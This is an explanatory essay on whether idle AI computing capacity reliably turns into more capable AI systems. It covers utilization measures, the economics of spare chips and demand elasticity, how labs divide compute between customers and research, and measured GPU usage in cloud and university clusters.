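# Does Idle Compute Reliably Get Absorbed into More Capable AI Systems?

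## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, and at any moment some of it is idle, meaning that it does no useful work. Some chips are stored in warehouses until a building with electricity is available, some are ready to use but have no customers yet, and some stall while data arrives. Many arguments about AI policy and investment rest on the assumption that idle compute will soon be put to use and will then lead to more capable AI systems.

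The strong form of the assumption is that spare compute always becomes capability, because somebody will soon use any available chips to build a better model. The weak form is that spare compute tends to become capability, but with delay and losses. Under the strong form, a count of chips is enough to roughly predict future AI progress, while the weak form also requires finding out how long the delay is and how large the losses are.

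Absorption means that spare compute is put to any use, and conversion means that the use produces a more capable model. Conversion requires absorption, but a lot of compute can be absorbed without any conversion. The claim that idle compute reliably gets converted is also different from the claim that the best models take enormous amounts of compute to build. The second claim can be true even while thousands of spare chips sit idle, because compute alone does not produce a capable model.

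### Chips, operations and models

Most AI compute comes from specialized chips. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images but which also suit neural networks, the programs behind current AI. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Data centers house thousands of these chips and connect them with fast links so that many can work on the same job.

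A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. As of mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI put the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in training, so 100,000 H100s running constantly at that speed would need about 58 days for a run of that size.

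Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. By early 2026 the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. H100e figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

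"Compute" can mean a stock of chips or a number of operations performed, and only the stock can be idle. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the compute that a developer uses for research, training and inference as separate from the compute it owns.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment, both of which use chips. During development, people design the model and then train it by processing vast amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. They then enhance the trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples. Deployment consists of inference, which means running the finished model, as happens each time a chatbot replies.

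R&D compute covers the final training run, which produces the version a developer releases, and the many smaller runs before it, in which researchers try out an architecture, a mixture of data or a training method. It also includes some inference, because laboratories run existing models to generate training data for new ones. A chip may do much the same arithmetic when generating this data as when answering a paying customer, so a count of busy chips does not show how much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers.

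### The four links

For spare compute to end in a more capable model, four things have to happen.

1. Somebody puts the spare chips to work.
2. The work is AI.
3. The AI work is research and training, as opposed to serving customers.
4. The research yields more capable models.

Suppose a cloud company finishes a hall of 10,000 chips six months before its main tenant needs them. If nobody will pay enough to cover the cost of running the hall, the chips stay off and the chain breaks at the first link. Otherwise, the company might rent the hall to one of three other tenants, and its accounts would look much the same whichever it chose. An oil company might use the chips to turn seismic surveys into maps of underground rock. That work has nothing to do with AI, so the chain breaks at the second link. A bank might use them to run a customer-service chatbot, which is AI work but doesn't make the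 model more capable, so the chain breaks at the third. An AI laboratory might spend the six months testing new architectures. Then only the fourth link remains in doubt, because the ideas may fail or the laboratory may lack the people to follow up the good ones.

The bank's rent can still lead from absorption to conversion, because revenue from inference pays for research. Income from serving customers this year may finance compute for experiments next year. This route is slow and indirect, and it depends on how the companies along the way decide to spend the money.

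Most spare compute can be lost before it reaches AI research even if no single link in the chain fails, because losses at successive links multiply. In an invented example, a laboratory has 100 units of R&D compute, and 20 spare units come onto the market. Of the spare units, 80 percent are used, 90 percent of those run AI work, and 40 percent of the AI work is research at the laboratory. Then 20 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 5.8 units, reach the laboratory's research, and its R&D compute rises by about 5.8 percent. The effect on progress depends on the research elasticity, which is the percentage by which research speeds up when R&D compute rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, research speeds up by about 2.9 percent. If every spare unit had gone to the laboratory's research, the gain would have been 10 percent.

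The third link is especially questionable. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute was going to inference because popular services run their models so many times, even though one training run takes far more compute than one inference.

### Four states that people call idle

The first of the four links is less simple than it looks because "spare" is ambiguous. People call chips "idle" in four quite different states.

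Some chips have left the factory but are in storage and not yet running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, and cautions that they may take more time to come online. A sales figure can therefore overstate the compute available for use.

Other chips are installed but unclaimed, meaning they have power and a network connection but no job. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators may deliberately leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Chips may also go unclaimed because a large training job needs many chips at once in a particular arrangement, which free chips scattered across a data center may not provide.

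A third group of chips is claimed but not running. A user or a job holds them, so nobody else can use them. They may be waiting for a program to load, for data to arrive, or for the system to save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the training progress so far. Others are unused because a company reserves enough chips for its busiest hour and keeps them when demand is lower.

Finally, chips may be running inefficiently, which means they are working but well below their peak speed. This can happen, for example, when numbers arrive from memory more slowly than the chip can multiply them.

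Each state calls for a different remedy. Stored chips need buildings and electricity. Unclaimed chips need a customer, and a lower price may attract one within days. Claimed chips need their holder to release them or keep them better supplied with work. Inefficient chips need better software, which a discount will not provide.

Three measures pick out these states, and reports often run them together under the name "utilization":

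- The allocation rate is the share of chips that some user or job has claimed.
- The busy rate is the share of time in which a chip is executing any work. A chip that spends all day on a pointless task has a busy rate of 100 percent.
- Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations that a model strictly needs, divided by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. At an MFU of 40 percent, the run that would take 58 days at peak takes about 145.

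Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips and installed 9,000 of them. Users have claimed 8,100 of the installed chips, for an allocation rate of 90 percent. The claimed chips are busy 80 percent of the time, and while busy they perform useful operations at half their peak speed. Their MFU over the whole period of the claim is therefore 40 percent. This figure already includes the pauses, so multiplying it by the busy rate would count them twice. The company gets the useful work of 3,240 chips running at full speed, or about 32 percent of what it bought. It could truthfully report a utilization of 90, 80, 40 or 32 percent.

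Google's engineers work with close relatives of these measures. Wongpanich and colleagues define the efficiency of a fleet of AI chips as a product of three factors:

ML Productivity Goodput = Scheduling Goodput × Runtime Goodput × Program Goodput

Scheduling Goodput resembles the allocation rate but is stricter, since it counts only the time in which a job has all the chips it needs simultaneously. A job that needs 1,000 chips and holds 999 contributes nothing. Runtime Goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that is not later lost. If a machine fails and wipes out the work since the last checkpoint, the hours spent on that work do not count, even though the chips were busy. Program Goodput compares the time a computation would take at the theoretical peak with the time it actually takes, so it is similar to MFU. In the Google fleet that the paper examines, Scheduling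 Goodput exceeded 95 percent for jobs of every size, but the other two factors could still be low.

### Who relies on the assumption

Investors need the fewest links in the chain to hold. They are betting that customers will use whatever the industry builds and pay enough to cover its cost, and that bet can succeed whether the chips run chatbots or train their successors. Nvidia told investors on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "the clouds are sold out" and that its installed base, including older generations, was "fully utilized". "Sold out" describes allocation, while "fully utilized" could refer to any of the three measures. Kelly (2026) reported in *‘Now, compute is revenue’* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that "compute is revenue" and that demand was accelerating. Nvidia announced data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter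 that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year, and Kerravala (2026) noted in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that management had raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to roughly 75 percent.

Advocates of governing AI through compute care about the later links. The fullest statement of their case is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, with contributors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide and chips can be counted. Owners can also keep other people from using their chips, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Finally, a handful of firms dominate key steps in making advanced chips.

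The paper also argues that capability depends heavily on compute. The compute behind notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and the paper says that "investments in compute have reliably delivered capability improvements". Part of the evidence is scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's measured error falls as its compute, data and size increase. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments to test ideas about algorithms. But the paper adds that compute alone does not determine capability, and that scaling laws do not always predict how well a model will do at a particular task. Laws that attach duties to models above a certain number of training FLOP draw on the same connection between compute and capability.

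One of the paper's proposals is that a government could buy most or all of the leading chips and release them gradually, as a central bank manages the money supply, to control the pace of AI progress. In the meantime, this "compute reserve" might recover some of its costs by letting people use the chips for graphics rendering or less risky AI projects. The compute would be absorbed, but the operator would deliberately hold back its conversion into more capable AI. The plan makes sense only if someone can distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones and enforce the restriction.

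Some people warn that a pause in AI development would backfire because of a compute overhang, a state in which developers could quickly make much more capable systems from existing compute if they chose to or were allowed to. This argument requires the whole chain to hold, and to happen fast. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave "less of a compute overhang" in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as a reason why reaching human-level AI sooner might make the subsequent advance more gradual. The idea is still part of the debate. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to one critic of pauses, lists "minimal compute overhang" among that critic's reasons for thinking that AI development is going well. Opponents of a pause also have arguments that don't depend on spare compute being used. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects that AI safety research would stagnate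 during a pause.

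## Economic theory: when spare compute is used and when it stays idle

The owner of an idle chip has usually paid for it already and can't get the money back by leaving it off. Economists call this a sunk cost, and it shouldn't affect the decision to run the chip. The owner is better off running any job that earns more than the running cost, which is mostly electricity and cooling.

Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that electricity for 1,000 H100s costs $50,800 to $317,500 a month depending on location, or roughly 7 to 43 cents per chip-hour. Suppose an owner needs $2 an hour to recover the full cost of a chip, and running it costs 40 cents. If the best offer is $1, the owner won't recover the full cost but still gains 60 cents an hour by accepting. Other owners with idle chips face the same choice, so they undercut each other until somebody rents the chips or the rent falls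 to the running cost. This argument only requires that somebody value an hour of computing at more than the electricity it takes, not that anyone be optimistic about AI.

It applies only to chips that already exist, though. A rent of $1 an hour gets those chips used, but nobody in this example would order another chip at that rent, so the stock stops growing.

### Elastic and inelastic demand

How far rents must fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by one percent. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the standard definition:

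elasticity = −(P/Q) × (dQ/dP)

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity buyers want, and dQ/dP is the change in quantity for a small change in price. Demand is elastic if the result is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

Suppose 20 percent more compute comes onto the market. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price has to fall by about 11 percent for all of it to be used, and total spending on compute rises by 6 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 31 percent, and total spending drops by 17 percent. All the chips are used in both cases, so absorption doesn't require elastic demand, but elastic demand gives the industry a reason to keep expanding. With an elasticity of only 0.1, the price would have to fall by 84 percent, from $2 to 32 cents, which is below the 40-cent running cost, so some chips would stay off.

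Elasticity also determines whether chips freed up by better software are put back to use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the original saving. Suppose a new technique halves both the compute needed for each AI task and the price of the task. With an elasticity of 0.5, people run 1.4 times as many tasks, and 29 percent of the chips become spare. With an elasticity of 1.5, they run 2.8 times as many tasks and need 41 percent more chips.

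Hull and Sattath work through an example in which wasted computing becomes useful. Bitcoin miners spend large amounts of electricity on calculations that have no use outside mining, and some designers want miners to do useful calculations instead, such as the matrix multiplications behind AI. In the example, customers initially buy 1 unit of useful computing at a price of 1, while miners use another 0.25 units on wasteful calculations. After the switch, the mining reward subsidizes useful computing. If the elasticity of demand at the starting price is 3, the price falls to 5/6 and customers buy 1.5 units. Total electricity use rises by 20 percent, from 1.25 units to 1.5, even though the wasteful mining has ended. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives a total of about 1.11 units, so electricity use falls, but customers still get 11 percent more useful computing.

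Demand for AI compute is elastic if its price elasticity is above one, and the available estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Hull and Sattath collect three estimates for rented cloud computing, none of which isolates AI: 1.2 from 2013 data, and more recent figures of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities "just above one" for language models and saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), found inelastic demand overall but a surge of new uses for some very cheap models.

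Other papers assume an elasticity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) sets it at 0.2 to 0.7, reasoning that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects it to be above one because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the boldest case for absorption, arguing that reasoning models have no natural saturation point because they can always use more compute for a longer chain of thought or a deeper search. But customers will pay for that compute only if the better answer is worth the extra cost.

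Discounts in the summer of 2026 show how easy it is to overestimate the price elasticity of demand for AI. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that efficiency gains would cut the price of one model, Luna, by 80 percent and of another, Terra, by 20 percent. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, took a further 50 percent off, bringing the total discounts to 90 and 60 percent. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, enough to raise spending on both. However, about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies. When a developer switches to Luna from a competitor's model, work moves from one company's chips to another's. Demand for a single product is thus more elastic than demand for AI as a whole,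 and only growth in total demand can absorb spare compute across the industry.

Growth over several years is even harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, the price fell about 25-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, while OpenRouter's weekly volume grew more than 13,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. This would imply an elasticity of around 3 if price were the only cause, but models also became able to do new kinds of work and many more developers joined the marketplace.

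The price of compute may also be a small part of what a user pays. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating the rebound as a law and argues that the relevant price is the total cost of a usable result. If a model's answer costs 50 cents and a person spends $5 worth of time checking it, halving the price of compute cuts the total by less than 5 percent.

### Why owners leave chips idle

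Idle chips can be worth their cost because they keep waiting times short. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs of random length arrive at random at a single machine and wait their turn. The average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

time in the system = service time / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of time in which the machine is busy. At a load of 50 percent, a job takes 2 service times on average, half of it spent waiting. At 90 percent it takes 10, and at 99 percent it takes 100. A company whose chatbot needs 2 seconds to answer would keep its users waiting 20 seconds at a load of 90 percent.

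Large fleets can run closer to full than small ones. If ten machines share one queue at 90 percent load, a job takes an average of only about 1.7 service times from arrival to completion, because it waits only when all ten machines are busy. The queueing argument therefore justifies a much smaller reserve, as a share of the fleet, for a big cloud company than for a small one.

Predictable peaks in demand also leave chips idle at other times. Suppose a chip costs a company $1 an hour to keep, and the company loses $10 for every hour in which it has to turn a customer away for lack of one. An extra chip is then worth having even if it sits idle almost 90% of the time. A laboratory can fill some of these gaps with small experiments that tolerate interruption, but a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks is much harder to fit into quiet hours at night.

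Renting out the last spare chips can even reduce a company's profit. Suppose a cloud company rents out 900 of its 1,000 chips at $2 an hour, and would have to cut the price to $1.70 for everyone to rent out the other 100. If each chip costs 40 cents an hour to run, the company earns $1,440 an hour at the higher price and $1,300 at the lower one, so it leaves the 100 chips off. Competition weakens this motive, since another company may take the customers. So does any way of discounting the spare chips without also cutting the price for existing customers.

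During a shortage, users may hold on to chips they don't need for fear of not getting them back. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and has no work for them for two weeks. Releasing them would save $672,000. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the company can't get them back in time, and the delay would cost $5 million, the expected loss from releasing them is $1 million, so the company keeps them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs in 2026 that had pushed up H100 rents by 40 percent, which could encourage this behavior.

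Higher rents also make it more profitable to sublet idle chips, so hoarding makes most sense when contracts forbid subletting or the idle period is too short to find a tenant. Hoarding can also reinforce itself, because each chip one company holds back worsens the shortage and gives other companies more reason to hoard. Only measurements inside clusters can show how many chips sit idle for this reason.

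A lower price also can't put chips to use if they lack something else they need, such as electricity. If a company has 10,000 chips but only enough electricity for 7,000, the other 3,000 produce nothing. By Spheron's figures, 3,000 H100s need more than 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. Hashrate Index, a trade publication for Bitcoin miners, says a grid connection is the hardest thing to get when building an AI data center, because utilities' waiting lists last several years.

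Other shortages limit what a chip can do without stopping it from running. Without fast network links, a group of chips can still process customers' queries but can't be used for a large training run. Without enough researchers to design experiments and interpret the results, a laboratory may have chips available but nothing useful to test on them. In both cases, other work can absorb the chips while their conversion into more capable AI systems stalls.

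### How a laboratory divides its compute

An AI laboratory has three main uses for a working chip: serving customers, capability research (which produces stronger models), and safety research (which makes models less likely to cause harm). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats these uses as competing for the same chips, and quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

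A laboratory that wants the most value from its compute will compare what one more unit would add in each use. Suppose another unit would bring in $5 from customers, but would add $3 to the company's expected future earnings if used for research. The laboratory then gains by moving a unit from research to customers. As it moves more units, serving customers adds less value because the best-paying ones already have what they want, and each further cut to research loses more value because the team drops its least promising experiments first. The laboratory stops when the last unit is worth the same in both uses. The same comparison applies to safety research, although its benefits are harder to price because many go to people outside the company.

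Each unit of spare compute goes to research only if research offers the best return on it. If paying customers are waiting for access, most new chips may go to serving them, but research may get more if the laboratory has a backlog of promising experiments.

The two uses also depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 percent within a year, mostly because competitors release newer models. A laboratory that used all of its compute to serve customers would soon have only outdated models to sell. OpenRouter's buyers can switch models more easily than most, so the decline is probably slower elsewhere.

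Developers also have a technical reason to balance training against inference. They can often get the same quality of answer by training a model more and using less compute per answer, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it use a tenth as much inference, it can get the same performance with 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. With that tradeoff, total compute is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. The argument assumes that the laboratory can predict demand and that the tradeoff remains possible, and it doesn't cover the many experiments that precede a final training run.

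Competition between laboratories pulls compute toward research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. In the model's main scenario, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses the top human experts. They would take 69 months if they jointly chose the share of compute devoted to research. Gan leaves revenue from current customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so the model can't show how strongly serving those customers draws compute away from research.

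### From extra compute to faster research

Gan's papers use the same equation for research speed, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains most fully. In words, it is

research speed = productivity × (R&D compute)^ε

The exponent ε is the research elasticity. Gan counts only capability research here and treats safety research separately. Productivity depends on how capable the laboratory's current models are, because better models can do more of the research. In Gan's scenario, productivity rises tenfold over the period.

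R&D compute has diminishing returns to research speed when the exponent ε is below one. With ε = 1/2, for example, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, of which 50 are in capability research, and it gains 20 more. If it splits them evenly between research and customers, its R&D compute rises from 50 to 60. Research speed is then √(60/50) ≈ 1.10 times what it was, a gain of about 10 percent. If all 20 units go to research, the gain is √(70/50) − 1, or about 18 percent. If they all go to customers, research gets no direct benefit. Other values of ε give different results:

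| Use of the 20 extra units | R&D compute | Gain if ε = 0.3 | Gain if ε = 0.5 | Gain if ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Split evenly | 60 | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| All to research | 70 | 11% | 18% | 31% |

Even with ε fixed at 0.5, the gain can be anywhere from zero to 18 percent, depending on the laboratory's choice. An outsider who knows only that the laboratory received 20 percent more compute can't tell where in that range the gain falls.

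The gain in speed also lasts only as long as the extra compute. If the laboratory has the 20 units for six months and uses them all for research, it gets about 1.1 months ahead of where it would have been. With an even split, it gains a little over two weeks. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so ordinary growth would add 20 units to the original 100 in about seven weeks. Spare compute matters more when growth is slow or when the spare stock is very large compared with what laboratories already have.

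Gan assumes ε = 0.5 for illustration rather than estimating it, and the conclusions can depend heavily on this choice. The paper on safety research examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In its main scenario, the compute should come from capability research if ε is below 0.31, however much compute customers could use once that research is finished. It should come from customers if ε is above 0.85, even if they couldn't use any of the compute that research would later free. Economic reasoning can show that more R&D compute speeds up research as long as ε is above zero and the laboratory has what it needs to use the chips, but estimating the size of the effect requires experiments and comparisons between models. Predictions of the effects of a pause based on this kind of model have the same uncertainty.

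### Revenue that buys later compute

Compute that serves customers can still contribute to research by paying for more chips. Suppose the 20 extra units all serve customers for a year and earn enough profit to buy 6 more. If the laboratory puts half of the new units into research, its R&D compute rises from 50 to 53, and with ε = 1/2 research speeds up by about 3 percent. That is a sixth of the gain from using the 20 units for research directly, and it arrives a year later. The gain could be larger if investors see the revenue and lend the laboratory more than it earned, or zero if the laboratory uses the profit to pay off debt instead of buying chips.

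Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, includes a broader version of this loop. AI systems do work that people used to do, the economy produces more, and investors put part of the additional output into chips, data centers and research. The model also includes forces that slow the loop, such as energy limits and the extra expense of expanding quickly (adjustment costs).

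For the industry as a whole, the supply of new chips limits this route in the short run. One laboratory can use its profits to outbid another, but if factories are already at full capacity, the total number of chips produced doesn't change. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, but these take time to build, and laboratories will again have to divide the new chips between customers and research.

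## Measurements of how busy AI chips are

Suppose a company has 10,000 working chips. Users have claimed 90 percent of them, the claimed chips are busy 60 percent of the time, and busy chips run at an MFU of 40 percent. The useful work the company gets is equivalent to

10,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2,160 chips

running at full speed, or about 22 percent of peak. The MFU here covers only the time in which the chips are busy, so the multiplication doesn't count the pauses twice.

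Other users could take only part of the unused 78 percent. The 1,000 unclaimed chips are available immediately. The idle time on claimed chips is equivalent to another 3,600 chips, but the holders would first have to release or share theirs. The remaining capacity, equivalent to 3,240 chips, is unused because busy chips run below their peak speed, and nobody else can rent it.

### Why busy chips run below peak speed

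An MFU of 40 percent is normal for a large training run. *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* (The Information, 2026) cites a researcher at an AI company who said that most leading developers struggle to exceed 40 percent. *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* (Mujtaba) gives a typical range of 35 to 45 percent and puts Meta at 43 percent and Google at 46.

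Memory accounts for part of the gap. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it reaches its peak of about 10^15 operations a second only if it performs about 300 operations for each byte it reads. Multiplying two large matrices can come close to that peak because it reuses each number many times. Adding two lists of numbers takes less than one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that step.

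Chips in a large run also wait for each other. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its share of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the other chips before the next step begins, so the slowest chip delays the rest. Developers often make chips repeat some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory, and MFU excludes the repeated calculations.

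Suppose one training step takes a second, and a chip spends 0.15 seconds of it waiting for other chips. If it runs at 47 percent of peak for the other 0.85 seconds, its MFU is 40 percent. A second customer couldn't use the remaining 60 percent, because the pauses are too short and the chip's memory still holds the model's weights and the intermediate results that the next step needs. Any delay the second customer caused would also hold up every other chip in the run.

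Better software can still recover part of the gap for the laboratory running the job. Raising MFU from 40 to 50 percent gives the laboratory 25 percent more useful compute from the same chips. It can use this compute directly in its training run, without entering a rental market where a bank or an oil company might outbid it.

### GPUs that companies rent in the cloud

The lowest widely reported figure for average GPU utilization is 5 percent, from the *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) by Cast AI, a company that sells software for reducing wasted cloud capacity. The sample covered customers' clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run Kubernetes, a popular system for assigning programs to machines, with GPU data up to April 2026. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the number of clusters as 23,000. The sample also supplied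 Cast AI's figures for ordinary processors, so probably fewer clusters had GPUs.

Cast AI measured working clusters directly, before their owners turned on its automation, which avoids the errors of a survey. But companies that install such a product probably suspect that they are wasting capacity, so their clusters may be idler than most. Cast AI also benefits from reporting low utilization because it sells the automation. Its president, Laurent Gil, said in the company's press release that automated optimization is "the only rational response" to the economics of cloud computing.

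An average across clusters can also differ greatly from an average across chips. Suppose 99 small clusters of 10 GPUs each run at 4 percent utilization, and one cluster of 10,000 GPUs runs at 50 percent. The average across clusters is then about 4.5 percent, but the average across GPUs is 46 percent. Cast AI's best example was a cluster of 136 H200s, a later version of the H100, which sustained 49 percent.

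The word "utilization" has more than one meaning even within Cast AI's report. In one case, a cluster's utilization rose from around 100 percent to between 200 and 300 percent after several programs began to share each GPU. A chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time, so this figure must be the number of GPUs that programs requested divided by the number that existed, which is closer to an allocation rate than to a busy rate.

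Even if the true figure were 25 percent rather than 5 percent, these companies would be leaving three quarters of their GPU capacity unused while prices were rising. Cast AI found that use varied widely within the day and between weekdays and weekends, which suggests that companies had bought enough capacity for their busiest hours. It also attributed the low use to hoarding.

Other vendors describe similar waste. In *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* (TechNewsWorld, 2026), Debo Ray, the founder of the infrastructure company DevZero, described clusters with 96 allocated GPUs at 23 percent utilization, where 31 copies of a program sat idle for 22 hours a day. Ray said some teams were waiting to run experiments on GPUs that their company already had without knowing it. Stevens's *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (December 2026) quotes a ScaleOps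 executive making much the same complaint about customers' unused capacity. Both companies sell remedies, so their examples are probably worse than typical.

### Research clusters at universities and Nvidia

Researchers with no commercial interest in the results have taken more detailed measurements on university clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) analyzes ten days of measurements from 319 GPUs at Princeton University, taken every tenth of a second in the fall of 2024. During those ten days, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs.

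The researchers measured how many of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculations, were active and for how long. They needed a better measure than the one in nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, which reports a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it. Each A100 GPU in the cluster has 108 streaming multiprocessors, and a job that uses just one of them can register as 100 percent utilization.

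By this measure, the cluster's compute utilization was only 29 percent, even though people were waiting to use it. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job that requested one GPU and two days for a job that requested several. Half of the jobs kept less than 5 percent of their GPUs' processing units active on average.

Jobs that never used their GPUs, such as forgotten reservations, took up only 2.8 percent of the reserved time, so most of the waste came from jobs that used a small part of a GPU while keeping other jobs off it. Users also have to estimate in advance how long a job will take, and only about a fifth of their estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, therefore couldn't predict when a GPU would become free or which job would fit into a gap.

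A more recent study counted pauses instead of unused parts of a chip. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 GPUs on an academic cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. They focused on jobs that lasted at least two hours, in order to exclude most debugging and interactive work. The time that these jobs held their GPUs divided as follows:

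- For 61 percent of the time, the GPUs were active.
- For 24 percent, no program was loaded on them, for instance because a job was still downloading a large model.
- For 15 percent, a program was loaded but almost nothing happened for at least five seconds.

The 61 percent is a generous estimate of useful work, because a GPU counted as active if any one of several signals, such as processor or memory use, rose above 5 percent. When a loaded program stalled, the pause often followed a transfer of data between the GPU and the rest of the server (48 percent of cases) or over the network (17 percent). Faster data handling could shorten these pauses, but fitting another user's job into them would be hard. According to the paper, its cluster doesn't represent industry, because universities run more short and experimental jobs.

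Between July and September 2026, researchers at Boston University's Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences reserved 60 percent of the faculty's GPU capacity and used 54 percent of the GPU-hours they had reserved (Boston University, 2026). Multiplying these figures, as in the opening example, shows that about 32 percent of the capacity was in use. The pool is small, equivalent to around 37 GPUs running throughout the three months, and the period includes the summer vacation.

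Nvidia reports far less waste on its own research clusters. According to *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools*, it cut idle waste from about 5.5 percent to about 1 percent. However, Nvidia counted a job as idle only after a full hour without GPU activity, so a job that used its GPU for one minute in every hour would not have counted.

Nvidia also ranked the problems it saw by frequency. Jobs often used their GPUs inefficiently, and GPUs that were claimed but unused were moderately common. Broken GPUs and healthy GPUs without a job were both rare. The ranking suggests that a well-run research fleet has few unclaimed chips, and that most of its lost capacity is on chips that jobs have already claimed.

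Records from larger industrial clusters often cover memory instead of activity. *Harvest* (2026), which proposes using one GPU's spare memory to store data for another, collects several of these records:

| Cluster | Study | GPU memory in use |
|---|---|---|
| A major cloud provider's GPUs, used only for inference | FlexPipe, 2026 | Mean 43%, median 29% |
| ByteDance's production cluster | MuxFlow, 2024 | 42% |
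| Kalos, used to develop language models | Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Over 75% on half of the GPUs |
| Alibaba, 6,500 GPUs with mixed work, 2020 data | Weng and colleagues, 2022 | A small fraction on many machines |

Memory use is a poor measure of how busy a chip is, because a GPU can keep a large model in memory all night without receiving a request. But spare memory does show whether a second job could fit on the same chip. On that evidence, many inference clusters could benefit from running more than one job per chip, while a cluster like Kalos would have much less room to do so.

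### What is known about the leading laboratories

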